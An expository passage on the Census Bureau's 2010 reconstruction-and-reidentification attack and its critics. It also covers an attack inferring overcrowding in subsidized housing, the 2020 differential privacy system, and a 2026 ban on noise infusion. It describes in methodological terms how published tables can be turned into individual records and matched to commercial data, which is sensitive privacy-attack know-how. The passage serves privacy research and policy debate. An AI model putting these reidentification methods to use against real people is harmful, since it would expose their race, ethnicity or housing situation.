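The Bureau had bought marketing databases from four companies between 2009 and 2011 to evaluate the census, and the researchers built one file from them. The databases listed names, addresses, sex and dates of birth, but not self-reported race or ethnicity. They were not very accurate, and only 106.3 million of the 286.7 million usable records (37.1 percent) agreed with a census response on the person, the block, the sex and the age band.

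The other file came from the census itself. It had the block, sex and age of 276 million people, 89 percent of the population, and an internal identity code in place of each person's name. For most of the remaining 11 percent, the census forms had too little information for the Bureau to assign a code. The file represents what an attacker would know if they had everyone's location, sex and age. An attacker is unlikely to have had such a file for the whole country in 2010, but a neighbour or colleague may know as much about a few people, and the Bureau found that the available commercial and government data were much better by 2020.

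Within each block, the program paired each reconstructed row with an unused record of the same sex and exact age, then made a second pass by age band for the rows left over. Each pair is a putative match, from which the attacker infers a particular person's race and ethnicity. The researchers then looked up that person's census response and counted the match as confirmed if the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity were all correct. Precision is the share of putative matches that were confirmed. An outside attacker could estimate it only by checking a sample of matches in some other way.

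With the commercial file, the attack made 166.1 million putative matches, of which 68.5 million were correct. With the census file, it made 267.8 million, of which 208.5 million were correct. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many correct answers guessing would have produced.

Abowd and colleagues ran the same matching with rows whose race and ethnicity came from simple guesses. One set of guesses always used the most common combination on the block, and the other picked a combination at random, in proportion to how common each was there. They also ran the matching with the confidential files themselves, to see how well an attacker could do if the Bureau had published them.

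| Source of race and ethnicity | Precision with the commercial file | Precision with the census file |
|---|---|---|
| Edited file | 49.4% | 86.1% |
| Swapped file | 48.5% | 85.3% |
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Most common combination on the block | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Random guess in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% |

Nationally, reconstruction was hardly better than guessing that each person had the most common combination of race and ethnicity on their block, and with the commercial file it was worse than guessing, as critics had pointed out. Most Americans live among people of their own race and ethnicity, so a table of race by block lets an attacker guess correctly for most people without any reconstruction. By the leave-one-out standard, most of the 208.5 million correct matches are not leaks, since the attacker would have made the same guesses about those people if they had never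 returned a form.

Even the edited file gives only 86.1 percent, although the attacker's information comes from it. Several people on a block often share a sex and an age, so the program may assign one person's race to another.

### People who differ from their neighbours

Repeating the swapping, tabulation and attack with each resident left out in turn would have taken far too much computing. Abowd and colleagues instead looked at people whose combination of race and ethnicity was not the most common one on their block, because leaving them out would obviously change what an attacker inferred about them.

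The paper explains the idea with an invented block of 20 men. Twelve are non-Hispanic White and one is Hispanic White. The Hispanic White man is 21 and all the others are 20. If he had not answered the census, a guess based on the block's totals could never have produced "Hispanic White", because the tables would show no such resident. With his answer included, guessing at random in proportion to the totals gives his correct race and ethnicity one time in 20. Reconstruction gives them correctly every time, because he is the only man aged 21. Removing one of the twelve non-Hispanic White men would hardly change what an attacker infers about the man removed.

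Of the 276 million people in the census file, 65.9 million differed from their block's majority in this sense. The next table shows precision with the census file for all of them, for those on blocks with zero solution variability, and for those on such blocks who were also the only person of their sex and age band on the block.

| People who differ from their block's majority | Number (millions) | Reconstruction | Random guess in proportion | Swapped file |
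|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.9 | 43.3% | 16.0% | 61.0% |
| On blocks with zero variability | 6.5 | 68.5% | 17.2% | 81.1% |
| On such blocks and unique by sex and age band | 3.4 | 95.2% | 20.2% | 95.6% |

Guessing the most common combination is right for at most 2.5 percent of the people in any of these rows. That comparison is unfair because the researchers chose these people for differing from the majority. The random guess is a fairer baseline, and the reconstruction did much better than it, especially on small blocks. On blocks with fewer than ten residents, precision for these people was 86.0 percent, against 31.8 percent for the random guess. On blocks with 1,000 or more residents, it was 22.1 percent, against 15.6 percent.

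Precision for people who differed from the majority on zero-variability blocks ranged from 60.3 to 95.4 percent across both attacker files, with or without the tract tables. Both extremes come from the commercial file, the lowest using the block tables alone and the highest adding the tract tables and the further requirement that the person be unique.

The study's most quoted result, from its abstract, is that an attacker can infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million "vulnerable population uniques" with 95 percent accuracy. This group is the last row of the table, but the 95 percent applies only to the 2,418,000 of its 3,364,000 people for whom the attack found a matching reconstructed row. The attack inferred race and ethnicity correctly for 2,301,000 people, or 68 percent of the whole group. For the 946,000 without a match, more than a quarter of the group, the block had no reconstructed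 row with their sex and age band, mainly because the Bureau had swapped their household elsewhere.

The 95 percent figure somewhat overstates how accurate a real attacker would be, for two reasons. First, the researchers used the confidential responses to decide who differed from the majority. An attacker would have to select targets by their reconstructed race and ethnicity, and would sometimes pick a member of the majority whose household the Bureau had swapped with a different one. Second, the researchers needed a person's census response to classify them, so they could include only commercial records with the right address. An attacker holding all 286.7 million records could not tell which addresses were right, and would be wrong more often.

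For people in their block's majority, guessing the most common combination was right for 99.7 percent, while the reconstruction was right for 88.5 percent, again with the census file. The added risk from the published tables fell on people who were unlike their neighbours.

An extreme case is one person in Montana, the only resident of the state who reported being non-Hispanic and of four races: White, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, and Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander. Only 7,460 people in the country gave that answer. The person lived on a block of 15 people, and anyone can find the row by reconstruction. Abowd and colleagues estimate a 95.2 percent chance that the reidentification is right, but this is the average for the whole group. The chance for this person may be lower, because the Bureau swapped households with a unique race on their block more often than others.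 It would still be far higher than the chance of guessing correctly from the state's totals, which is about one in a million.

### What the attack left out

The reconstructed rows have only five attributes and don't show who lives with whom. The 2010 tables also counted people by their relationship to the householder, in 20 categories that include spouse, adopted child and parent-in-law. Abowd and colleagues explain which tables an attacker would add to reconstruct this attribute, but they did not do it themselves. Their concern that published tables could expose same-sex couples, adopted children or tenants with more occupants than their lease allows is therefore a reasonable but untested projection from the method. The reconstructed rows do include race and ethnicity, which the researchers note are often missing for children in commercial databases because the law restricts collecting such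 data.

The attacker recovers the swapped file. Zero solution variability means certainty about that file, but not about whether a person listed on a block really lived there. Abowd and colleagues did not try to undo the swaps. They argue that an attacker with good outside data could detect some of them, for instance when a household fits an address on a nearby block better than the one in the reconstruction. If so, their results understate the risk, but they did not test how often this would work.

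The attack also did not use names to infer race and ethnicity. A real attacker could often guess ethnicity from a target's name, probably more accurately than the random guesses used for comparison. Reconstruction's advantage over guessing might therefore be smaller for people whose surnames strongly suggest their ethnicity. It would remain for someone like the Montana resident, who reported four races, a combination no surname would suggest.

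In other respects the attack was weaker than it could have been. It used a fifth or less of the published table sets, and when several lists fit the tables, it used whichever one the solver returned. A statistical model that gave more weight to likely combinations, such as children who share a race with adults on their block, might have corrected some of the errors on larger blocks.

Outsiders can check the reconstruction using a public archive, which contains all the code, the published tables, and the reconstructed rows for 29 tracts where every block has zero solution variability. Both the summary version of the study, which Abowd and colleagues issued as a Census working paper in August 2025, and the longer technical report draw on this archive. The reidentification rates are harder to check because they depend on the confidential responses. The Bureau's policy allowed the journal's editor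 and referees to verify those calculations, but other researchers have had to test the claims with public data.

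## Disputes and independent tests of the census result

Until April 2021, the Census Bureau had described its attack only in slides and tweets. That month its chief scientist, John Abowd, gave a fuller account in Alabama's lawsuit against the government, and outside researchers began to check the claims. Their objections mostly concern these early results. Abowd and his colleagues answered several of the objections in the version of the study accepted in 2025.

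### Would random people match as well?

The Bureau reported early on that 46.48 percent of reconstructed rows matched a real resident on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the Bureau had never calculated how many rows would match by chance. Ruggles directs IPUMS, an archive of census data for researchers.

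Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes and filled them with people whose sex and age they drew at random from the national distribution. They then drew 10,000 more random people and looked for each of them on every block. In 52.6 percent of cases, someone on the block had the same sex and age. For race and ethnicity, they gave everyone the most common combination on the block, which is right for 77.8 percent of people. Multiplying the two rates gives a match rate of 40.9 percent, not far below the Bureau's. They also noted that the Bureau's match rate was about three times as high on large blocks as on small ones, although small blocks should be the easiest to reconstruct. Chance would explain this, because a large block is more likely to include someone of any given sex and age.

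Abowd and colleagues reply that the simulation counts matches too generously. It accepts a random person if anyone on the block shares their sex and age, so one resident can match many random people. The Bureau's program pairs each row with a different resident. On a block of 250 residents where every combination of two sexes and 80 ages is equally likely, a random person has about a 79 percent chance of matching someone. If 250 random people must each match a different resident, only about 57 percent will. The true benchmark for chance is therefore lower than 40.9 percent, though far from zero.

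Much of the dispute also concerns exact age. On blocks with fewer than ten people, the Bureau matched just over 20 percent of rows, while the simulation got sex and age right only 2.6 percent of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper explain that the tables of age by race use bands of about five years, so a guess at the exact year will be right about one time in five. They add that anyone could rearrange those tables into rows for individuals with near-perfect accuracy. The Bureau later reported a similar result, a 91.9 percent match with people's own answers when age is compared by band.

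The simulation's rule for race gives the wrong race for everyone whose race differs from the majority's on their block. About 23.8 million such people lived on blocks with fewer than 100 residents. The attack's inferences about them were right more than half the time, and at least 32.6 percentage points more often than random guesses weighted by the block's totals.

Ruggles and Van Riper also cited an early Census Bureau experiment as evidence that the matches arose by chance. When the Bureau swapped half of all households, the match rate fell only from 44.6 to 42.7 percent, which suggested that it hardly mattered who lived on a block. In the accepted study, however, swapping half of all households gave a match rate of 32.7 percent, compared with 46.6 percent for the published tables, so some of the matches did depend on who lived there.

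### Guessing race from the block's totals

*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis 2022) inferred people's race and ethnicity without reconstructing any records. The Bureau had reissued its 2010 counts with the noise it planned to use for 2020. Francis found the most common race and ethnicity on each block in those noisy counts and guessed it for every adult there. Measured against the ordinary 2010 tables, the guesses covered 98 percent of people and were right 75 percent of the time. The Bureau's attack was also right 75 percent of the time, but it covered only 85 percent of people and required knowing each target's sex and age as well as their address. The simple guess was almost never wrong for the 11 percent of people living on blocks where virtually everyone gave the same answer.

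Francis calls this a "non-attack". Francis thinks guessing someone's race from their address doesn't violate their privacy, because the Bureau publishes block totals so that people can learn what each block is like. On this view, the Bureau counted harmless guesses as successes. If such guesses did violate privacy, the new noise would fail to prevent them. A high reconstruction rate can also be harmless. For example, anyone could use two noisy counts of men and women to rebuild a table of thousands of rows with a single column for sex, without learning anything about any individual.

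Francis also suspected that the Bureau's own attack would do about as well on the noisy data. The Bureau has since run that attack, and it did little better than random guessing for the people most exposed in 2010.

### Leaving one person out

The Bureau's researchers agree that learning a block's demographic makeup is not a disclosure about an individual. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 percent of residents identified as White alone in 2020, so a guess that a particular resident is White will probably be right whether or not that person returned a census form.

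The leave-one-out baseline compares what an attacker can infer about each person from the real tables with what the attacker could infer from tables made without that person's row.

Suppose a block has ten residents, none of them Hispanic. Nine are White, including a man called Tom. The tenth, Lena, is Asian and the only woman aged 40 to 44. The attacker knows each resident's address, sex and age.

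| Target | Race of the other nine | Guess the most common race | Guess in proportion | Real tables, target included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 8 White, 1 Asian | Right | Right 8 times in 9 | Right |
| Lena | 9 White | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Tom's answer barely changes the tables, but Lena's adds their only Asian resident, a woman aged 40 to 44.

Across all ten residents, guessing the most common race is right 90 percent of the time, guessing in proportion 80 percent, and reconstruction 100 percent. Reconstruction's whole advantage over guessing the most common race comes from Lena. The averages don't show this, so someone who saw only them could conclude that reconstruction adds little, as the critics did from the national figures.

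Abowd and colleagues could not recompute the tables with each resident left out in turn, so they let their simulated guessers use block totals that include the target. This favours the guessers. In Lena's case, a guess in proportion to the totals would be right one time in ten, whereas a guess based on totals that exclude her would never be right. The attack's measured advantage over guessing is therefore, if anything, an underestimate.

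However, the baseline can miss disclosures about a whole group. In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) imagine data showing that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in a zip code have cancer, which they consider a breach of confidentiality. A test that removes one person at a time finds almost no leak, because the other nine men's records still reveal his diagnosis. They compare several ways of measuring risk and conclude that none can meet every reasonable requirement. They favour comparisons with and without a person's data because these meet the most.

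### How many reconstructions fit

Muralidhar disputed the Bureau's claim that an attacker could reidentify 179 million people, or 58 percent of the population, arguing that the number of possible reconstructions is practically infinite. Muralidhar and the computer scientist Josep Domingo-Ferrer made a similar argument in 2023 and added that reconstruction is different from reidentification.

The number of possible reconstructions matters less than how much they differ. Suppose a block has 20 adults, each in a five-year age band, and the block tables determine everything about them except their exact ages. There are 5^20 possible reconstructions, about 95 trillion, but they all match on every person's sex, age band, race and ethnicity. Solution variability, which measures how much the reconstructions differ, was zero for 97 million people and at most 20.1 percent nationally.

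The objection is stronger for the other 211 million people, since an attacker cannot be sure that every row on their blocks is right. The attacker may still be able to establish some facts about those blocks with certainty. In *Research highlights*, the privacy blogger Ted describes an attack by Terrance Liu and colleagues that lists possible claims, such as that a block has exactly one resident aged 70, then uses integer programming to find those that hold in every reconstruction that fits the published data.

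Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, argue almost the opposite, that reconstruction is trivial. Their example is a Manhattan block with 50 women aged 22 to 24, whose race and ethnicity can be worked out from the tables without an optimization program. The tables show that 44 of the women are White, five are Asian and one is of some other race. Two of the 50 are Hispanic, and 43 are non-Hispanic White, so one White woman must be Hispanic. The block has no Hispanic Asian residents, so the other Hispanic woman must be the one of some other race.

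By their count, this kind of arithmetic recovers everyone on 88 percent of occupied blocks. This is more than the 70 percent with zero solution variability, perhaps because they treat everyone who reported two or more races as one group, while the Bureau's attack separates all the combinations. They conclude that the Bureau was wrong to blame advances in computing for the danger, and must have known in 2010 that people could do this. They are criticizing the Bureau's reasons for changing its methods, but their result supports its central finding that the tables amount to individual records. The result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that countless reconstructions make any one of them unreliable.

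Muralidhar and Ruggles have a stronger argument about relationship to the householder, which the attack did not reconstruct. No block table combines this variable with sex, age and race, so they expect that attempts to reconstruct it would usually leave many possible solutions. The Bureau has published no results that would settle this.

### Attaching the right name

Muralidhar and Ruggles also object to how the Bureau matched names to reconstructed records. If a block has ten non-Hispanic White women aged 22 to 24, an attacker can attach any of their names to any of the ten rows. The Bureau's program attached them arbitrarily and counted all ten as confirmed. Muralidhar and Ruggles call the confirmation circular because the identity code the Bureau checks comes from the attacker's file, not the reconstruction. They put the share of people who are unique by sex and age group at 17.4 percent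 and argue that only these people could be reidentified. Abowd and colleagues give 44 percent, but they count anyone who is unique on their block by sex and either exact age or age band.

An attacker who only wants to know the women's race does not need to know which row belongs to which woman, because all ten rows list the same race. But the attacker would reach the same answer if any one of the women had not responded, so the critics are right that matches like these are poor evidence of harm.

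The critics have shown that the Bureau's national rates greatly overstated the danger to a typical resident. But their simulations do not explain the Bureau's strongest result, the 2.3 million correct inferences about people who were unique in their block by sex and age band and differed from the block's majority.

### Ranking rows by confidence

Dick, Dwork and colleagues (2022) tested whether an attacker could tell which reconstructed rows to trust when many reconstructions fit the published statistics. None of the researchers worked for the Census Bureau. Their paper, *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023.

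Their program starts with a table of random rows and adjusts it step by step to bring its counts as close as possible to the published ones, then rounds the result to valid rows. The starting point and the rounding are random, so each run gives a different table. They ran it 100 times and ranked the rows by how often they appeared. They adapted the program from a method for making synthetic records, and point out that it could also attack synthetic records that reproduce precise published counts, since an attacker can recompute the counts from the rows.

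The researchers had no access to the confidential records, so they treated an artificial version of the 2010 Census that the Bureau had published as the real one. They took one tract from each state and 300 blocks, and computed the same kinds of counts that the Bureau's attack had used.

One test split each area's rows at random into two halves, to separate what an attack learns about particular records from what could be guessed by knowing the neighbourhood. The attack used counts computed from one half, while the baseline guessed that the most common rows in the other half would also appear in the attacked half. Weaker baselines drew rows from the surrounding county, the state or the whole country. The split resembles leaving one person out, except that it removes half the residents at once. Researchers use similar comparisons to test generators.

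When the attack started from random rows, it beat every baseline except the one drawn from the same block or tract. It beat that local baseline too when it started from the baseline's own rows. On tracts with the block column removed, more than 90 percent of the attack's top-ranked rows were correct, down to a rank equal to half the number of distinct rows in the tract. The local baseline was unrealistically strong because the artificial census has an unusually large number of rows that appear exactly five times. When such a group is split at random, both halves have at least one copy 94 percent of the time.

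Dick and colleagues also attacked data from the American Community Survey, a yearly Bureau survey with many more questions, using only counts that combine two or three columns. On this data, the attack beat the local baseline even from a random start. These results show that precise counts reveal more than the general pattern of an area. Dick and colleagues acknowledge that the attack produces a ranking but no probabilities, so an attacker would not know how far down the list to trust it.

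Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023), in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, reran the experiments with the same code and found that the top-ranked rows were the most common ones. In every setting, the row that appeared most often in the reconstructions was also the one the most people shared. Rows that only one person had, about 10 percent of the total at block level, were not among the top-ranked rows. They conclude that an attacker who follows the ranking would target the people who are hardest to identify.

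Dick and colleagues replied that having the same row as someone else does not protect a person. If two 46-year-old married men have identical rows, an attacker who recovers the row learns the income of both. Sánchez and colleagues answered that the reconstructions include 4 to 48 times as many false rows as there are distinct real ones, so the attacker would find several contradictory incomes for these men. But that count includes every row that appeared in any of the 100 runs, and an attacker who follows the ranking would ignore rows that appeared only once or twice.

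The two men are in the same position as the ten men with cancer, on a smaller scale. Their shared row exposes them, but each man's own record adds little to his exposure because the other's record reveals the same facts. The experiment also provides little evidence about people like Lena. Five of the six blocks from each state were either the state's largest block or chosen to be a fraction of its size, and large blocks have the most repeated rows. When Dick and colleagues grouped their blocks by size, the attack did better on the smaller ones.

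### Overcrowded homes

The critics also doubt that the information is worth stealing. Ruggles and Van Riper note that anyone can look up much of it in voter and property records. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the census, finds no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Jarmin and colleagues reply that attackers have no reason to announce a success, and that the Bureau generally does not confirm suspected breaches. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence of safety.

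Steed, Qing and Wu (2024), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Public Statistics to Residents of Subsidized Housing*, studied a more sensitive fact, whether too many people live in a subsidized housing unit. Tenants can face eviction for this, and some leave children off their census forms for fear of being found out. The US housing department's guideline is two people per bedroom. The department publishes the number of bedrooms in the units of each subsidized property, and the 2010 Census tables give the number of households of each size on a block.

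Suppose a block has 12 households, all in subsidized units. Ten of the units have one bedroom and two have two bedrooms, and the census shows three households of four people. At least one of those three households must be in a one-bedroom unit. Steed and colleagues automated this reasoning with an integer program that searches for any arrangement of households that fits the published figures without breaking the occupancy guideline. If none exists, the block must have at least one overcrowded home. In a few hours of computing, they found 1,004 such blocks among the 10,224 they examined. On most blocks, reconstructions could differ from one another in every row, so an attacker can be certain of a sensitive fact about a block even when the individual rows remain uncertain.

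To test protections, they simulated the households on all 10,224 blocks, of which 4,590 (44.9 percent) had at least one overcrowded home. They then ran the attack on unprotected counts, counts made after swapping households at a 10 percent rate, and counts with differentially private noise modelled on the 2020 system.

| Protection | Blocks flagged | Flagged blocks that had an overcrowded home | Share of all such blocks found |
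|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,391 | 100% | 52% |
| Swapping | 1,532 | 98% | 33% |
| Differential privacy | 6,703 | 56% | 84% |

Swapping hid some of the blocks, but an attacker could still trust almost every block the program flagged. One likely reason is that swapped households must have the same number of people, so swapping does not change how many large households a block has. With differential privacy, the program flagged two-thirds of all blocks and was right only slightly more often than random guessing.

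The attack was less reliable for individual homes. Among households that were unique on their block, it found 11 percent of those breaking the guideline, and 63 percent of the households it flagged were actually breaking it. These figures assume the attacker had accurate data on each household's race and number of bedrooms, and on whether it included a child. Swapping barely changed the 63 percent figure, while differentially private noise lowered it to 37 percent.

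These rates come from simulated households and an imitation of the Bureau's swapping, whose real settings are secret. With the real 2010 figures, errors in the records could cause both false alarms and missed cases. The Bureau estimates that it counted 3.7 percent of renters twice and missed 8.5 percent. Steed and colleagues did not try to identify any real household.

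## Protections in use: the 2020 system and the 2026 ban on noise

The differentially private noise in Steed and colleagues' simulation imitates the system that the Census Bureau built for the 2020 Census. The system's central program, the TopDown algorithm, adds noise to counts of residents, turns the noisy counts into a complete file of artificial residents, and computes the published tables from that file. The Bureau can no longer use the algorithm for new products because a June 2026 order forbids noise.

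### How the TopDown algorithm works

The program starts from the edited file, before any swapping. For the redistricting tables, which states use to draw electoral districts, it sorts residents into 2,016 kinds, one for each combination of living quarters (eight types), age (adult or child), ethnicity (Hispanic or not) and race (63 categories). It counts the residents of each kind in the nation and in every state, county, tract, block group (a cluster of neighbouring blocks) and block.

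It then adds a random whole number, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, to each of these counts and to some useful sums, such as the number of adults in each area. Sets of counts that receive more of the privacy budget get less noise. The Bureau divides the budget in a unit called ρ (rho), because shares of ρ add up. If each person belongs to exactly one count in a set, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√ρ, so counts are typically off by one person when the set receives a ρ of 1 and by ten when it receives 0.01.

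For the redistricting tables, the Bureau gave the counts of people a total ρ of 2.56 and split it like this:

| Level | Share of the budget | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | 0.06 |
| State | 35.1% | 0.90 |
| County | 10.9% | 0.28 |
| Tract | 16.8% | 0.43 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 0.78 |
| Block | 4.0% | 0.10 |

Blocks received very little of the privacy-loss budget. Even if the program had used the whole block share on one set of counts, the noise would have had a standard deviation of about three people, and the program actually had to divide that share among several sets.

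Noisy counts are inconsistent with one another and can be negative, so the program then adjusts them. It starts with the nation and works down, which explains its name. At each level, it finds the non-negative numbers that add up to the totals already set for the level above and are as close as possible to the noisy counts. It then rounds them to whole numbers.

Suppose a block group has three blocks with 30, 15 and 5 residents, and the program has already set the total at 50. The noisy counts are 33, 18 and −4. The closest non-negative numbers that add up to 50 are 32.5, 17.5 and 0, which the program might round to 33, 17 and 0. The smallest block then loses all its residents, and the other two gain some. The real program does this for all 2,016 kinds of resident together.

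The Bureau kept a few totals exact: the population of each state, the number of housing units on each block, and the number of dormitories, prisons and similar facilities of each type on each block. Differential privacy does not cover these numbers. Because the state totals are exact, the Bureau's guarantee compares two tables that differ in one person's answers, whereas the version given earlier compares two tables of which one lacks the person.

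In the last steps, the program turns the final numbers for each block into rows. If they put three non-Hispanic Asian adults in households on a block, it writes three identical rows. The resulting file, which Abowd and colleagues call the Microdata Detail File, has one row for each resident counted. The Bureau computes the tables by counting its rows.

The 2020 system is therefore a generator, and the residents in its file are synthetic records. Unlike the toy generator in the county survey, which stores exact shares and draws rows at random, the TopDown algorithm adds noise before it fits anything and writes out its fitted counts directly, so all its randomness lies in the noise. Converting the counts into rows does not use the edited file, so by the post-processing property it does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

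### What the budgets guarantee

In June 2021 the Bureau set the privacy-loss budget for the redistricting tables at ε = 19.61, with 17.14 for counts of people and 2.47 for counts of housing units. The allowed probability of failure, δ, was one in ten billion. A test version two months earlier had used an ε of 12.2, which the Bureau raised to make the tables more accurate. Later tables, which include exact ages and family relationships, used additional budget.

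An ε of 17.14 gives almost no guarantee of protection for a whole census record, because it allows a probability ratio of about 28 million. In the worst case, seeing the tables could raise an attacker's confidence in a claim about a person from one in a million to more than 96 percent.

The guarantee is stronger for some facts. Suppose an attacker knows which block group someone lives in and wants to find out which block. Moving that person to another block in the group changes only the block counts, so only the block share of the budget matters. That share corresponds to an ε of about 3, or a probability ratio of about 20. An attacker who initially considered two blocks equally likely could then become at most 95 percent sure of one of them.

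With budgets this large, the case for the 2020 system rests mainly on how it stands up to realistic attacks.

### The same attack against four defences

Abowd and colleagues ran the 2020 system on the 2010 answers, with the settings the Bureau used for its detailed 2020 tables, and repeated their reconstruction attack on the result. They also tested swapping 5 percent and 50 percent of all housing units, and a version of the suppression rules from the 1980 Census.

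The next table gives the share of reconstructed rows that matched people's own answers, with age compared by band. The last two columns cover the 3.4 million "vulnerable population uniques" from the original attack, whom the 2010 tables exposed most. Both columns are for an attacker who has the census file.

| Release | Rows matching, all blocks | Rows matching, blocks of 1–9 people | Precision for the most exposed | Share of the most exposed inferred correctly |
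|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2010 tables | 91.9% | 74.0% | 95.2% | 68% |
| 5% swapping | 91.1% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 92% |
| 50% swapping | 62.6% | 53.0% | 77.9% | 47% |
| 2020 system | 36.6% | 8.0% | 21.8% | 4% |
| Random guess in proportion | – | – | 20.2% | 15% |

Swapping 5 percent of homes protected the most exposed people less than the 2010 method had, because the experiment, unlike the Bureau in 2010, did not swap more homes on small blocks. The attacker was still right more than three times out of four when half of all homes were swapped.

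The 2020 system reduced the attacker's precision to about the level of guessing. It also cut the number of people about whom the attacker could infer anything from 2.4 million to 671,000, because the noise changes how many people of each sex and age appear on a block. Swapping at a low rate leaves these quasi-identifiers mostly intact, so the attacker can still find a row for almost everyone.

The protection was not perfect. Among people who differed from their block's majority, precision against the 2020 system averaged about 20 percent, compared with 16 to 17 percent for random guesses. Abowd and colleagues regard these as approximately the same. The gap of about four percentage points is small compared with the 27-point gap they found for the 2010 tables, though the two figures are not for exactly the same people.

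The researchers also attacked the artificial records directly, as if the Bureau had published them in place of the tables. Precision for the most exposed group was again 21.8 percent. Having the records helped only with exact ages. Of the artificial records, 24.6 percent matched a real resident's exact age and other answers, compared with 18.9 percent of the records reconstructed from the tables. Because the noise is added first, the same protection covers both records and tables, which the Bureau's 2010 rules had treated differently.

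An important limit of the test is that the attack treats the published counts as exact, which was true in 2010 but not in 2020. An attacker who modelled the noise, or who had good outside data on households, might do better, and a guarantee with an ε of 17 or more does not rule that out. Abowd and colleagues claim only that the system defeats the attacks they modelled.

Suppression failed because it would have removed too much of the data needed for redistricting. Under the 1980 rules, the Bureau withheld small counts and sometimes whole tables. Applying those rules to the four redistricting tables from 2010 would have replaced as many as 83.8 percent of the cells with zeros and withheld as many as 87.7 percent of the block tables. Mapmakers build new districts out of blocks, so they could not have drawn districts of equal population from what remained.

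The heavily reduced release under the 1980 rules would not have been safe either. If a table shows 13 residents, 12 of them White, and hides the remaining count, readers can work it out by subtraction. Agencies prevent this by also hiding some larger counts, a method known as complementary suppression. The 1980 rules did not include this method, so the release would have had no provable defence against reconstruction.

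### What the noise cost data users

A file in which only about a third of the rows match a real resident may still give good totals. Errors on individual blocks partly cancel when the blocks are added together, and the program ties every block to totals for larger areas that it measured with less noise. The share of matching rows rose from 8.0 percent on the smallest blocks to 76.0 percent on blocks with 1,000 or more people.

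The Bureau tuned the redistricting tables so that, in any area of at least 500 people, the share belonging to the largest racial or ethnic group would be within five percentage points of the census answers at least 95 percent of the time. Abowd and colleagues cite a Bureau evaluation that found the tables fit for redistricting and for enforcing the Voting Rights Act. They also cite Christ, Radway and Bellovin (2022), who found the system about as useful as swapping for redistricting, with better privacy.

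In *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021), outside researchers Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues simulated districts using the Bureau's test releases. They found that the system's counts were systematically too low in racially or politically mixed precincts, which could bias maps in ways that are hard to predict. They also concluded that states would probably fail to meet the equal-population standard as courts currently interpret it.

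Their evidence comes from test data with a smaller privacy budget than the final tables, so it probably overstates the errors in what the Bureau published. But they traced the errors to the repair step, and a larger budget reduces those errors without eliminating them. The noise is unbiased before repair, but the repair program cannot publish negative numbers, so it turns some empty cells into small positive ones and has to take those people from larger groups.

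Kenny and colleagues also found that the noisy data still allowed accurate predictions of a person's race from their name and address. Abowd and colleagues reject this as evidence about privacy, arguing that the predictions would be about as accurate if that person's record were left out of the data. Their argument does not address the finding about mixed precincts.

The 2020 system reduced accuracy most in small areas. Some blocks in the 2020 tables have child residents but no adults, because the program did not require blocks with children to have an adult. The Bureau advises people to combine blocks rather than rely on single ones. This works for districts but is less help to someone studying a village.

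Abowd and colleagues found that 5 percent swapping was the only defence about as accurate as the 2010 tables, but it also left people most exposed. Swapping at 50 percent was far less accurate than the 2020 system on most statistics.

### Synthetic records before 2020

The Bureau had published synthetic records long before the TopDown algorithm. OnTheMap, an online tool launched in the 2000s, shows where workers live and work. The workplaces come from payroll records, but the home blocks are synthetic. For each workplace area, the generator takes the real distribution of workers' homes, mixes in imaginary workers spread over possible home blocks, and draws new homes from the mixture. If a single employee commutes from a remote block, the imaginary workers make it hard to tell whether a synthetic commuter from there reflects a real one.

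The designers showed in 2008 that this method satisfies a relaxed form of differential privacy. But with millions of possible home blocks, protecting everyone requires so many imaginary workers that the map shows many commutes that nobody makes. The designers reduced the problem by grouping distant blocks and ruling out some implausible homes.

The SIPP Synthetic Beta combined the Survey of Income and Program Participation, which follows households' incomes over several years, with government records of earnings and benefits. Statisticians modelled each column from the others and replaced nearly all values with draws from the models. They added no noise calibrated to a privacy budget, so the file has no formal privacy guarantee.

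The synthetic file came with a validation service to guard against wrong conclusions. Researchers could develop an analysis on the file, and Bureau staff would then run the same program on the confidential data and return the results after a privacy check. Because nobody had to rely on the synthetic file for a final answer, it was acceptable for the models to miss some relationships.

In a third project, which never reached the public, the Bureau was developing fully synthetic records to replace the sample of individual records it publishes from the American Community Survey. Bureau officials told researchers about the work in 2021, and many objected, because a synthetic file preserves only the relationships its makers thought to model, and people use the real records to look for new ones.

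The survey was also due to get differential privacy. The Census Bureau told the survey's subscribers that it had ruled out doing this before 2025 because the survey's sampling design is so complex. It wrote that "the science does not yet exist" to do it comprehensively, and that it expected the work to continue past 2025.

### The order of June 2026

On June 4, 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, reversed course. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as Department Administrative Order 216-26, bans "noise infusion" from all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces figures such as gross domestic product.

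Of the two remaining methods, the department prefers coarsening, which means giving less detail by rounding, grouping or using ranges. It permits suppression only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would largely destroy a product's accuracy or usefulness. Under a final clause, nothing in the policy overrides the law.

The department defines noise infusion as modifying data by adding random values to certain entries. This describes the TopDown algorithm well but fits swapping and synthetic records only loosely, since neither adds random values to entries. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, from August 2026, nevertheless lists both as noise infusion. The ban therefore rules out swapping, the method used in 2010, as well as the TopDown algorithm used in 2020.

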